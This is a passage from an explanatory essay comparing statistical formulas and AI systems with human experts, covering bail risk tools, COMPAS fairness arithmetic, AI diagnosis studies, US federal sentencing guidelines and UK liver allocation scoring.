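The overall average is the average of these group scores, weighted by group size. A forecast for one group does not affect any other group's score, so the forecaster can choose the best *p* for each group separately. The defendants affect their group's score only through *q*, the outcome rate among people with the same data, so once the scoring rule is fixed, the best forecast depends only on *q*.

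The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, (*p* − *y*)². The group's average is then

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster can't change *q*(1 − *q*) but can reduce (*p* − *q*)² to zero by setting *p* equal to *q*. Suppose ten defendants have identical records and three of them will miss court.

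| Forecast for all ten | Score for each who misses | Score for each who appears | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The best forecast for everyone in the group is 30%, the group's rate, which gives an expected score of 0.21. Suppose a judge instead forecasts 10% for half the group and 50% for the rest, for reasons unrelated to who turns up. The judge's average forecast is still exactly right, but noise worsens the expected score by 0.04, to 0.25.

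The proof shows that nobody who has only the same data can do better than the group's rate. An expert who knew the rates and always applied them would do equally well, so the proof does not show that experts must do worse than formulas. It also does not show that any particular formula is good. Nobody knows *q* in advance, so a formula has to estimate it from past cases, and the estimate will be poor if those cases are few or people have changed since. Twenty yes-or-no facts define more than a million groups, most of which will have no past cases, so a real formula has to use data from similar groups. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems because people change, while medical risk scores may stay the same for decades, long after they have stopped working well.

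### The measure and the winner

The best forecast depends on the scoring rule, even when the facts are the same. For the same ten defendants, the best forecast under the Brier score is a 30% chance of absence for each. If the court counts correct yes-or-no answers, the best rule is to predict that all ten will appear, which is right seven times. If the court instead treats an unexpected absence as four times as bad as a false alarm, predicting that all ten will appear incurs 12 penalty points, while predicting that all ten will be absent incurs 7.

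Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" for the idea that once people have agreed on how to score decisions, finding the best one is a mechanical problem, which machines are good at solving. People still have to decide what the score should count.

The century of evidence is therefore less surprising, but it still has value. Parole boards do want to know who will reoffend, and before anyone tested this, many people would have expected experienced psychiatrists to predict reoffending better than a list of 21 points.

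### The broken leg

In Meehl's best-known example, the expert knows a relevant fact that the formula leaves out. An actuarial table gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on a Friday, but anyone who knows that the professor has a broken leg this Friday will ignore the table. Similarly, the Harris County defendant's record of a missed court date counted against him until he explained to the magistrate that he had been in custody elsewhere.

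Meehl accepted that clinicians can notice such things, but wanted to check how often they were right. Suppose a judge talks to the ten defendants, decides that four of them are unreliable, and forecasts 75% for those four and 0% for the other six. If three of the four miss court and the other six all appear, the judge's Brier score is 0.075, far better than 0.21, the best score possible from the records. If one of the four and two of the six miss court, the score is 0.375, far worse than 0.21. The judge may feel equally sure in both cases. Meehl concluded that we should ignore clinicians' exceptions if they prove less accurate than the table, and that "always the actuary will have the final word".

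The reply is fair, but checking is hard. Broken-leg cases are rare and varied, so a judge who makes six exceptions a year would need many years on the bench before anyone could tell whether they were good. A court can add a common exception to its forms so that the formula can use it, but it can't list every exception in advance. Some judges do seem to use private information well. Sunstein, as quoted by Conversable Economist, cites work on bail in which an algorithm outperformed 90% of judges but the best 10% outperformed the algorithm.

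### Bail in New York

Bail should suit a formula well, because the judge's legal task is mostly to make a forecast. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning model on New York City cases and simulated the results if it had made the decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime, while also reducing racial disparities. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, so the first figure should not be read as a 24.7% fall in offences such as robbery.

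Two problems make such comparisons difficult. One, which researchers call the selective labels problem, is that nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull also faced this problem. A jailed man might not have behaved like a released man with the same record, because the judge may have jailed him for something that isn't in the record, such as a threat he made at the hearing.

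Kleinberg and colleagues got round much of this problem as Arnold, Dobbie and Hull did, by relying on New York's near-random assignment of cases. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 18 miss court, and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100, of whom 14 miss court. The model then picks the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to be hypothetically jailed. If six of those ten were among the people who missed court, 80 released defendants remain, of whom 12 miss court. That is two fewer absences than under the strict judge, with the same number released, and the researchers know what all 80 did. This does not work for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so for them Kleinberg and colleagues tried a range of assumptions.

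The other difficulty, the omitted payoff problem, is that a judge may care about things the researchers' measure leaves out. A judge who releases a risky defendant because the defendant is the only person looking after two small children has not necessarily misjudged the risk. Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail partly because the law narrows what a judge may consider, and their results held up when they allowed for judges giving weight to a defendant's job or marriage. The problem would be much worse in sentencing, where judges are also supposed to consider punishment and deterrence.

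The study also found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Strict judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than just the next riskiest. Judges seemed to give too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people accused of minor crimes and to treat low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous. A model trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did, presumably because it copied their usual reasoning without the day-to-day variation.

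Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data while assuming less about what judges want, and found that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Letting an algorithm decide the cases in which judges made such mistakes improved on the judges alone, but letting it decide every case had no clear advantage, because the comparison depended on how much one minds jailing people relative to missed court dates. This result is more modest than the original headline figures and probably more reliable.

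### The scores that courts really use

Kleinberg and colleagues built their model for research. Most American courts use something much simpler. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) adds up points for nine factors, much as Burgess did. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) compared its recommendations with judges' own decisions in a setting where the judge could ask for a signature, a small cash bond or a large one. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the PSA misclassified more defendants than the judges did and raised more false alarms about reoffending, so following it would have meant needlessly harsh bail.

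A common measure of such tools is the AUC, the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffends than to a randomly chosen person who doesn't. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. A review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, found values from 0.64 to 0.73, so even the best ranks such a pair wrongly about a quarter of the time. More sophisticated methods may not help much, because courts record only a few facts about each defendant. Simulations have given mixed results on whether machine learning beats the older formulas on such data.

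Another weakness of reoffending studies is that they usually count arrests or convictions. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and police make more arrests in places where they patrol more. A formula can therefore predict arrests well and still be wrong about who commits crimes. Missed court dates are a better test, since the court itself records them.

### COMPAS and two kinds of fairness

The best-known dispute about these tools concerns COMPAS, a commercial risk score. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The company that sold COMPAS replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both claims can be true. When recorded reoffending rates differ between groups, a score that means the same thing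 for each group will almost always wrongly label one group high risk more often than the other.

Suppose that 50 of 100 people in group A will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in group B. A tool labels some of each group high risk, with these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Of those, share who reoffend | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Share of reoffenders whom the tool labels high risk | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
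| Share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels high risk | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

People who get the label are equally likely to offend in both groups, and the tool identifies the same share of future offenders in each. But among people who would not have offended, those in group A are four times as likely to get the label as those in the other group.

Let *b* be the share of a group who reoffend, *v* the share of high-risk labels that prove correct, and *t* the share of reoffenders who get the label. In a group of *n* people, the number of correct labels is *n* × *b* × *t*. For each correct label there are (1 − *v*)/*v* wrong ones. Dividing the wrong labels by the number of people who do not reoffend, *n* × (1 − *b*), gives

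false alarm rate = [*b*/(1 − *b*)] × [(1 − *v*)/*v*] × *t*.

If *v* and *t* are the same in both groups, the false alarm rates can be equal only if *b* is the same too, or if the tool makes no false alarms. A court could demand stronger evidence before labelling anyone in group A. Suppose this reduces group A's false alarms to 5 of 50, which matches group B's 10%, but the tool then catches only 15 of group A's 50 reoffenders. A high-risk label would now be right 75% of the time in group A and 60% in group B, and the tool would miss more of group A's reoffenders.

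Which measure matters more depends on the question. A judge wants a score to mean the same thing for everyone, while a defendant who would not have reoffended wants the same protection from a false alarm as anyone else. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a review of 11 studies in which pretrial tools generally predicted about equally well across racial groups, although three of the studies found them less accurate for defendants of colour. Most of this research tested only whether a score meant the same thing across groups, so it doesn't show whether false alarms were equally common.

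Replacing the formula with a judge would not avoid the conflict, because the same arithmetic applies to any judge who sorts people into "safe" and "dangerous". Judges also do not publish their thresholds, so it is harder to see which kind of unfairness they have chosen. The arithmetic also relies on recorded rates. If group A's rate is higher partly because police watch its neighbourhoods more closely, a score that meets the company's standard perfectly will still pass that difference on to defendants.

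### AI and doctors on test cases

Language models have changed what Meehl's comparison can cover in medicine. They can read free text, so nobody has to turn the patient's story into 21 points first, and they can suggest a diagnosis without being given a list to choose from.

The largest gap in recent studies comes from MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that runs several AI agents as a panel of doctors that suggest diagnoses, choose tests and check each other's reasoning. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka doktorları geride bıraktı! Teşhis testinde yüzde 83 başarı* describes the version published in *Science*. The system starts with a short case summary and must request all other information. Another AI program answers from the case file, or makes up a plausible finding if the file has none. On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis 83.2%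 of the time. Generalist doctors, who could consult reference materials, averaged 36.1% on a set of 56 cases. On 325 cases drawn from emergency department records, the figures were 80.3% for MAI-DxO and 46.8% for doctors.

Most of the gain seems to come from the underlying model, not the panel. According to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, GPT-5 with a short prompt got 78.9% of the difficult cases right by itself, at an estimated cost of $8,400 per case for tests and other care. The panel added about four percentage points and saved about $3,000. The panel made no significant difference on the emergency cases.

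The comparison disadvantages the doctors. Medical journals publish such cases because they are unusual, and a real generalist would usually send the patient to a specialist, but the study included no specialists or teams. An earlier version, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), reported an average of 20% for the doctors, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the test's design. The simulation also leaves out patients who forget to mention a symptom. Still, a gap of more than 40 points is difficult to explain away, and the emergency cases were not chosen for a medical journal.

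In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024. On five cases about how to manage a patient, its median score was 89%, against 34% for doctors with the usual reference materials. On six diagnostic cases that have never been public, it scored 97% and the doctors 74%, though with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. It was not significantly better than doctors at listing the diagnoses that would be most dangerous to miss.

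Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, cite a benchmark in which ChatGPT Health, a service for the public, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of true emergencies. A system that is excellent at naming rare diseases may therefore be poor at identifying who needs to go to hospital urgently, which matters more for a patient at home with chest pain.

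### AI and doctors with real patients

Brodeur and colleagues also used the records of 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department. The o1 model and two experienced doctors read the same text and gave their likely diagnoses at three moments. Two other doctors graded the answers blind and could almost never tell which came from the model. The table shows how often each gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

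| Moment | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First examination by a doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest when patients arrived, when the least information was available. This fits Meehl's view that people are poor at using rates, though it may surprise those who think judgement matters most when facts are scarce. The model was given ordinary, incomplete hospital notes. Newer models are probably better than o1.

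The study meets Meehl's condition that the doctors and the model have the same information, but this also limits it, because the two doctors never saw the patients. A doctor in the room could have noticed that someone was grey and sweating, and much of the information in the notes came from questions a nurse or doctor had asked. Emergency doctors also put much of their effort into deciding who needs treatment first and who can go home, which the study did not score. No patient was treated based on the model's answer.

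*Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (Feng, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses data from free health checks that China offers to couples planning a pregnancy. The data include doctors' judgments of which pregnancies were at risk of a bad outcome and, more unusually, the outcomes themselves. By a strict statistical standard, a fairly simple algorithm did better than 46.1% of the doctors. The data did not show that it was better than the rest. When the researchers replaced the weaker doctors' answers with the algorithm's, the share of risky pregnancies detected rose by 46.6% and the false alarm rate fell by 10.1%. The algorithm replaced about half of the doctors who had worked only in township clinics, compared with about 40% of those who had worked only in the larger county hospitals, so patients with the least access to good doctors would gain the most.

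The same paper contains a warning about nearly all studies that compare a machine with "the average doctor". Suppose two doctors are each as skilled as a machine. One rarely raises the alarm, catching 50% of risky pregnancies with false alarms for 10% of the safe ones. The other raises it often, catching 90% with false alarms for 50%. On average, they catch 70% with false alarms for 30%. The machine, set to the same false alarm rate, might catch 78%. It looks better than the doctors, although they are just as skilled. Like some of the radiologists, they differ only in their thresholds, and the clinic could recover the eight points by getting them to agree on one. In the Chinese data, some doctors labelled nearly every patient high risk and others almost none.

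The Boston trial of Google's AMIE, in which patients chatted with the system before an appointment, is closer to everyday practice. Libnanews' *AMIE* (2026) reports that the final diagnosis was among AMIE's first seven suggestions in 90% of cases, among its first three in 75% and first in 56%. These figures measure AMIE's agreement with the clinic, whose diagnoses were not always independent of AMIE's. Clinicians returned a questionnaire after 60 of the 98 visits, and in 44 of those they had read AMIE's report before seeing the patient. One clinician thought the mention of lymphoma on AMIE's list might have frightened the patient, a kind of harm that accuracy scores don't measure.

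There is now strong evidence that AI makes better diagnoses from text, but much weaker evidence that patients do better when AI works alone, because hardly anyone has tried this with real patients and followed their health.

### From a better forecast to a decision

If the law requires a judge to decide on risk and a formula predicts risk better than the judge does, a judge who ignores the formula needs a reason. A strong feeling about the defendant is not enough unless somebody has checked how often such feelings are right. London argues, about doctors, that those who prefer the less accurate decision-maker bear the burden of proof, and the argument seems just as good for judges.

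Recht objects that people affected by a decision care about their own case more than about the average. This is true, but it doesn't clearly favour the expert, because someone who has no idea whether they will get a good judge or a bad one has only averages to go on. Conversable Economist would prefer an algorithm to decide bail for a loved one if the judge were unknown. Recht's stronger objection is that doctors and judges often consider benefits that the score doesn't count. A more accurate forecast of eye damage would not help Helen decide how much to fear an episode of low blood sugar while driving.

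Smith's sentence is mostly not a forecast. A tool could estimate whether he will rob another bank, but no later event could show that eight years was the right punishment, so Meehl's comparison can't be used to test that judgment.

Some outcomes are also close to unpredictable, for experts and formulas alike. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams received detailed data on thousands of American children from birth to age nine and tried to predict how the children and their families would be doing when the children were 15. According to Sunstein, the best methods were only somewhat better than guessing, and barely better for events such as a parent losing a job. Even if a formula beats every expert on such a question, its predictions may be too inaccurate to justify drastic action against a family.

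Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan (2024) go further in *Against Predictive Optimization*, questioning whether it is legitimate to make decisions about people by maximising the accuracy of predictions. In a passage that Recht quotes, they object that treating pretrial risk as a prediction problem does not help anyone to "discover better interventions". A score might put a defendant's chance of missing court at 35% without showing whether he forgets dates, can't get time off work or means to run away. The 35% also depends on the court's present arrangements. If the court texted defendants the day before or paid their bus fare, the rate might fall, and some people whom the formula would have jailed could safely go home. Defenders of prediction can answer that a good score would help the court decide who should get the bus fare. But somebody has to think of paying the fare first, and nobody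 will get that idea from comparing how well judges and formulas choose between jail and release.

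## Where discretion was deliberately cut back: sentencing guidelines and organ allocation

Governments replaced much of the discretion of some officials with formulas before anyone proposed using a language model as a judge. Between 1987 and 2005, American federal judges had to use a grid to set most sentences. Since 2018, a formula has determined which British patient gets the first offer of many donated livers. Both schemes have run long enough for researchers to compare their results with those of the earlier systems.

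### Judge Frankel's complaint

In 1973 Marvin Frankel, a federal judge in New York, published *Criminal Sentences: Law Without Order*. At the time, a federal judge could give a bank robber anything from probation to 20 years without explaining the choice, and appeal courts hardly ever interfered. Frankel called these powers "terrifying and intolerable for a society that professes devotion to the rule of law". The experiment in which judges' sentences for the same offender differed by more than 17 years appeared the following year and supported his complaint.

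Frankel wanted a commission to write sentencing guidelines. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, a short 1986 retrospective, he explained that judges would still weigh each defendant's characteristics, but the guidelines would set the approximate weights, which would no longer vary "with judicial tastes".

Congress adopted the idea of sentencing guidelines in the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984. Liberals and conservatives both backed the Act because they wanted equal treatment, and conservatives also backed it because they thought many judges were too lenient. The Act created the U.S. Sentencing Commission to write the guidelines. It also abolished federal parole, so that offenders would serve most of the sentence the judge announced.

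### How the grid works

The grid has 43 rows for the seriousness of the offence and six columns for the offender's criminal history. Each of its 258 cells gives a sentencing range, mostly in months.

Suppose that John Smith's bank robbery had frightened the teller but not hurt her, that he took a few thousand dollars, and that he pleaded guilty in a federal court. Robbery starts at level 20. Taking a bank's money adds two levels and brandishing a gun adds five, while a prompt guilty plea takes off three. His offence level is

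20 + 2 + 5 − 3 = 24.

Smith has no record, so he falls in the first column, where level 24 gives 51 to 63 months. If he had already served two prison terms of more than 13 months each, he would be in the third column, with a range of 63 to 78 months.

While the guidelines were mandatory, the judge could choose any sentence within the range but could go outside it only in limited circumstances, such as when the Commission had not adequately considered some important feature of the case. The manual described an offender's employment record as "not ordinarily relevant" and ruled out personal financial difficulties as a reason for a lower sentence. Smith's year without work would therefore usually have counted for nothing, even if the judge wanted to consider it. The guidelines gave much more weight to things that are easy to measure. *Booker v. United States and Its Place in the History*, written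 20 years after the guidelines stopped being mandatory, argues that federal sentencing still relies too heavily on drug weight and the amount of money lost.

### Mistretta and Booker

Many judges resented the change. According to *Reviewing the Sentencing Guidelines*, more than a hundred district courts struck down the Act. The Supreme Court upheld it by eight votes to one in *Mistretta v. United States* (1989), holding that Congress had given the Commission enough guidance and could leave the details to it. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, calling the Commission "a sort of junior-varsity Congress" and objecting that it was making law without being a legislature.

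Congress further restricted judges' discretion in 2003 with the Feeney Amendment (Ulmer and Light, 2011). Two years later, in *United States v. Booker*, the Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines non-binding. A jury had convicted Freddie Booker of an offence involving at least 50 grams of crack cocaine, and the evidence it heard supported a sentence of up to 262 months. At sentencing, the judge found it more likely than not that Booker had dealt in a further 566 grams and had obstructed justice. Those findings raised the range to between 30 years and life, and the judge sentenced him to 30 years.

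Bissonnette (2006) explains in *"Consulting" the Federal Sentencing Guidelines After Booker* that the Court in *Booker* found that mandatory guidelines violated the Sixth Amendment right to trial by jury, because they required longer sentences based on facts that no jury had found and the defendant had not admitted. The Court therefore made the guidelines advisory. Judges must still work out the range and "consult" it, but Bissonnette points out that the Court did not explain what consulting meant. In *Gall v. United States* (2007), the Court told appeal courts to defer to trial judges who sentence outside the range.

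The grid still strongly influences sentencing. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Sourcebook of Federal Sentencing Statistics* covers 66,662 cases from the year to September 2025. Judges sentenced within the range in 51.5% of cases, up from 41.9% in 2022. Another 31.2% of sentences were variances, in which a judge goes outside the range for general reasons listed in the statute, such as the offender's history. Some judges may stay within the range because they agree with it, and others because they use it as a starting point. A change in the mix of crimes could also explain the recent rise, so it doesn't necessarily mean that judges have become more willing to follow the grid.

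The Commission has meanwhile stopped listing exceptions in advance. Judges used to calculate the range, consult the manual's provisions on departures from it, and then consider the statute's general factors. The National Law Review reports that amendments in 2025 removed the middle step. The broken-leg problem partly explains why the list was of limited use. The manual could cover common exceptions, but judges already relied mostly on their general power to vary the sentence.

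### Differences between judges before, during and after

The mandatory guidelines made judges' sentences more alike. Anderson, Kling and Stith found that the gap between two typical judges fell from 17%, or 4.9 months, just before the reform to 11%, or 3.9 months, from 1988 to 1993. The improvement was real but small for such an elaborate system. However, their method detects only level noise, so it would miss any reduction in pattern noise.

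Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, used records of almost 400,000 defendants to study what happened when judges regained discretion. Yang relied on the random assignment of cases, as the New York bail studies did, and found that differences between judges had doubled since the guidelines became advisory. Some judges kept sentencing below the guideline range about as often as before, while others began to do so three or four times as often.

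The rise after 2005 is better evidence than the fall after 1987 that binding rules reduce noise, because two changes in opposite directions are harder to attribute to coincidence. Neither result shows that the more uniform sentences were better. A judge who began sentencing below the range in 2005 may have been correcting a guideline that was too harsh for everyone.

### The dispute over race

It is less clear whether discretion also widened the gap between Black and white defendants. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2012) estimated that Black men's sentences were 19.5% longer than those of similar white men in the years after *Gall*, up from 5.5% during the strict period from 2003 to 2005. That increase seems to support binding rules.

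Ulmer, Light and Kramer (2011), in *Racial disparity in the wake of the Booker/Fanfan decision*, had already challenged the Commission's 2010 report. They analysed who goes to prison separately from how long prisoners get, whereas the Commission had combined the two by counting probation as a sentence of zero months. They also included years before 2003. In their analysis, the gap in the length of prison terms was no wider under advisory guidelines than in the earlier mandatory years, although Black men had become relatively more likely to go to prison at all. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the baseline, because the gap was unusually small from 2003 to 2005 and any later period looks worse by comparison.

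In *Free at Last?*, Yang found that the gap grew by nearly two months, or about 4% of the average sentence, after *Booker*. The gap was larger among judges appointed after *Booker*, who had never sentenced under mandatory guidelines. This suggests the old rules had shaped the habits of judges who had worked under them.

These studies mostly compare defendants whose guideline ranges were similar, so they cannot detect unfairness in the ranges themselves. For many years, federal law treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder cocaine, and most people sentenced for crack were Black. A judge who followed that ratio exactly would show no racial bias in such a comparison. Congress reduced the ratio to 18 to one in 2010.

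### Whether discretion moved to prosecutors

*Free at Last?* also reports an older criticism, that the guidelines took power from judges and gave it to prosecutors, who choose the charges and negotiate guilty pleas. In Smith's case, the prosecutor could add a charge of brandishing a gun during a violent crime, a separate federal offence that carries at least seven years on top of any other sentence. The gun would then no longer raise the offence level for the robbery, which would be 20 + 2 − 3 = 19. The range for the robbery would be 30 to 37 months, but Smith would have to serve at least another 84 months for the gun offence.

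| | Robbery | Gun charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor charges robbery only | 51–63 months | none | 51–63 months |
| Prosecutor adds the gun charge | 30–37 months | 84 months | 114–121 months |

The facts are the same in both rows, but the second range is about twice as long. Before the guidelines, a judge who thought a charge too harsh could often make up for it by choosing a lenient sentence from a wide range. Mandatory guidelines removed most of that discretion. *Booker* restored it for the robbery but not for the gun, because it left statutory minimum sentences in place. A judge today can reduce the robbery sentence to almost nothing, but Smith will still get seven years for the gun.

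Prosecutors also control one of the main ways to avoid a statutory minimum sentence. If a defendant helps to convict someone else, a judge can go below the minimum for that reason only when the prosecutor asks. In 2025, 8.2% of federal sentences were below the guideline range because of such help.

The Commission had foreseen that prosecutors could control sentences through generous plea bargains. To protect the judge's role, it told judges to count what the offender really did, even if the prosecutor had left it out of the charge. Fact-finding of this kind lengthened Booker's sentence, and the Supreme Court found the rule incompatible with the jury's role.

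There is good evidence that prosecutors use this power unevenly. Yang found that they did not charge mandatory minimums in every eligible case, and seemed to decide partly based on which judge would sentence the defendant. *Free at Last?* found that they responded to *Booker* by charging Black defendants with longer minimums. Rehavi and Starr (2014), in *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences*, followed cases from arrest and found that Black defendants got sentences almost 10% longer than white defendants arrested for the same crimes. Prosecutors' initial charging decisions explained most of that difference. Black defendants' odds of facing a charge with a mandatory minimum were 1.75 times those of white defendants.

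All of this evidence comes from cases after 1987, and most of it from after 2005. It shows that prosecutors have wide discretion and that it matters who exercises it. It does not measure how much they gained from the guidelines, because prosecutors chose the charges before 1987 too. But the arithmetic of Smith's case makes some gain very likely, since a charge matters more when the judge cannot compensate for it. Prosecutors also rarely have to explain a charge in public, while judges have to give reasons for a sentence.

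### Ranking patients for a liver

A liver that goes to one patient cannot go to another, so doctors who allocate organs face a problem that sentencing judges do not. Until March 2018, most adult livers in the UK went first to a nearby transplant centre, whose doctors chose the patient. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* describes how the National Liver Offering Scheme then began to offer livers from donors after brain-stem death to named patients on a national list.

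A scheme could rank patients by need (who will die soonest without a transplant), by utility (who will live longest with one) or by benefit (how much longer each would live with one than without). *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* explains that the UK chose benefit after a simulation in which ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life overall.

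NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) sets out the procedure. The most urgent patients come first, followed by several small groups, such as children with a rare liver cancer. For most remaining livers, a computer takes the adults whose blood group and weight suit the donor and gives each a Transplant Benefit Score. It uses 16 facts about the patient, such as age and the results of blood tests, and six about the donor. Let *L*(*t*) be the patient's predicted chance of being alive *t* days from now with this liver, and *W*(*t*) the chance without a transplant. The score is in effect

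Σ [*L*(*t*) − *W*(*t*)], added up over each day of the next five years,

which is the number of extra days of life that the patient can expect in that time. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer, and the patient's centre has 45 minutes to accept it.

### Younger patients and the five-year limit

The limit of five years has a large effect. Take two patients, with invented figures and certain futures for simplicity.

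| | Aged 65 | Aged 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 1 year | 3 years |
| Survival with a transplant | 15 years | 40 years |
| Full gain | 14 years | 37 years |
| Gain within five years | 4 years | 2 years |

The older patient gets the liver, even though the younger one would gain far more from it. A similar pattern appeared among real patients assessed by Edinburgh's transplant unit. The score predicted that, without a transplant, those over 60 would live a median of 263 days and those aged 25 to 49 a median of 861 days. With a transplant, it predicted about 1,600 days for both groups, because it cannot predict more than five years for anyone. The median predicted benefit was therefore 1,317 days for the older group and 706 for the younger one, although the two groups were equally ill by the usual measures.

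Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that a patient group pointed this out in 2015, three years before the scheme began. The designers had chosen five years because longer follow-up data were not readily available. Narayanan and colleagues also observe that the score mostly measures need, because predicted survival with a transplant is about the same for nearly everyone. Yet the main argument for adopting the score was that it would predict the benefit of a transplant. They describe Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient who found out by accident that the score existed, then learned that her doctors could not override it and she could not appeal.

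Ranking older patients first can save more lives if another suitable liver arrives in time for the younger ones. Suppose a second liver will arrive in two years. Both patients live if the 65-year-old gets the first and the 30-year-old gets the second, but the older patient dies if the order is reversed. However, the score ignores what waiting is like, because it counts only whether someone is alive. TechInformed, citing BBC figures from 2023, reports that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than those over 60. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, one patient describes waiting more than three years, too ill to work, and then starting a career again from nothing at 39.

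The score also mistakenly predicted that patients with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than otherwise identical patients without it, as Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) pointed out in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. A doctor choosing between two such patients would probably have noticed the mistake. According to Narayanan and colleagues, cancer patients rarely received livers through the score during its first three years, and the designers revised it in 2022.

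PSC Support accepts that fewer people have died waiting since the scheme began, and Narayanan and colleagues say that follow-up studies confirm this, but the official figures are less impressive. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that before 2018, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. Covid disrupted some of those years, so the figures cannot show what would have happened under the old system, but they suggest that the early benefit may not have lasted.

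Doctors still make many of the choices. A surgeon can refuse an offer, and one patient received 34 offers in the scheme's first seven and a half years. About a quarter of transplants use livers from donors who died after their hearts stopped, and these livers go to a centre that chooses the patient. Some doctors have used them to help younger people whom the score disadvantages. PSC Support calls this a lifeline in *NLOS*, its response to a draft official review in September 2025, and asks the health service to keep it until a fairer formula is working.

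### Kidneys that bypass the list

In the United States, the formula still officially determines who is offered an organ, but people increasingly ignore it. For each donated organ, a computer produces a ranked list of matching patients. A local procurement organisation, which recovers organs and finds recipients for them, is supposed to offer the organ to each patient's hospital in that order. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) reports that a well-matched kidney went to a man 3,557 places below Marcus, who was first on the list and had waited nearly ten years.

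Out-of-sequence transplants used to be rare. Hooper Lundy's *New Study Finds Disparities in Out-of-sequence Distribution of Donated Kidneys* (2025) summarises research that found 342 out-of-sequence kidney transplants in 2020, or 2% of those from deceased donors, and 2,927 in 2023, or 16%. Yu's *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (2026) puts the number of out-of-sequence kidneys at 4,595 in 2024. Across all organs, procurement organisations skipped patients in 19% of transplants from deceased donors that year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. These figures may be too low, because *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation* found that some organisations' record-keeping conceals part of their out-of-sequence allocation.

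The usual justification is that a kidney deteriorates while hospitals turn it down. After hundreds of refusals, a procurement organisation that calls a surgeon likely to accept may save a kidney that would otherwise be wasted. On this view, patients on the list lose nothing, because none of them would have received it. Incentives make refusals common. The American Society of Nephrology explains that regulators judge hospitals partly by their transplant outcomes, which discourages hospitals from taking doubtful kidneys, while procurement organisations have reason to place as many as they can.

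Organisations do not seem to leave the list only to rescue kidneys that might go unused. If they did, they would leave it late and mainly for poor kidneys. Yu reports that the median point at which they left it moved from 393rd place to 28th. ConsultantLive adds that, in about half of the cases studied, only one of a donor's two kidneys was allocated through the list in the normal way. Two kidneys from the same person are usually of similar quality, so quality is unlikely to explain the difference. The share of kidneys that nobody used also rose between 2020 and 2023. This gives the practice little support, though it does not prove that skipping patients fails to save kidneys, because organisations may have been recovering more doubtful ones.

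Marcus and Smith both complain that the formula constrained the official its designers had in mind, the judge or the doctor, and left more power with someone earlier in the process. Prosecutors decide which facts go into the sentencing grid, and organ procurement organisations decide when to stop following the allocation list.

### Who writes the formula and who can correct it

Few of the people subject to these formulas had much say in them. The President appoints the members of the Sentencing Commission, and their amendments take effect unless Congress objects. A working group of the transplant service recommended the liver scheme's benefit score in 2014, and the British Liver Trust says senior staff of NHS Blood and Transplant make the final decisions about changes.

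Narayanan and colleagues argue that automation has favoured the ethical view that years of life should be maximised, because it is easy to calculate. No committee would want to decide how many points a heavy drinker should lose. Narayanan and colleagues would accept this view if a democratic process had chosen it, but not if officials had adopted it for convenience. Democratic approval offers limited protection, though, since an elected Congress treated a gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder cocaine in sentencing.

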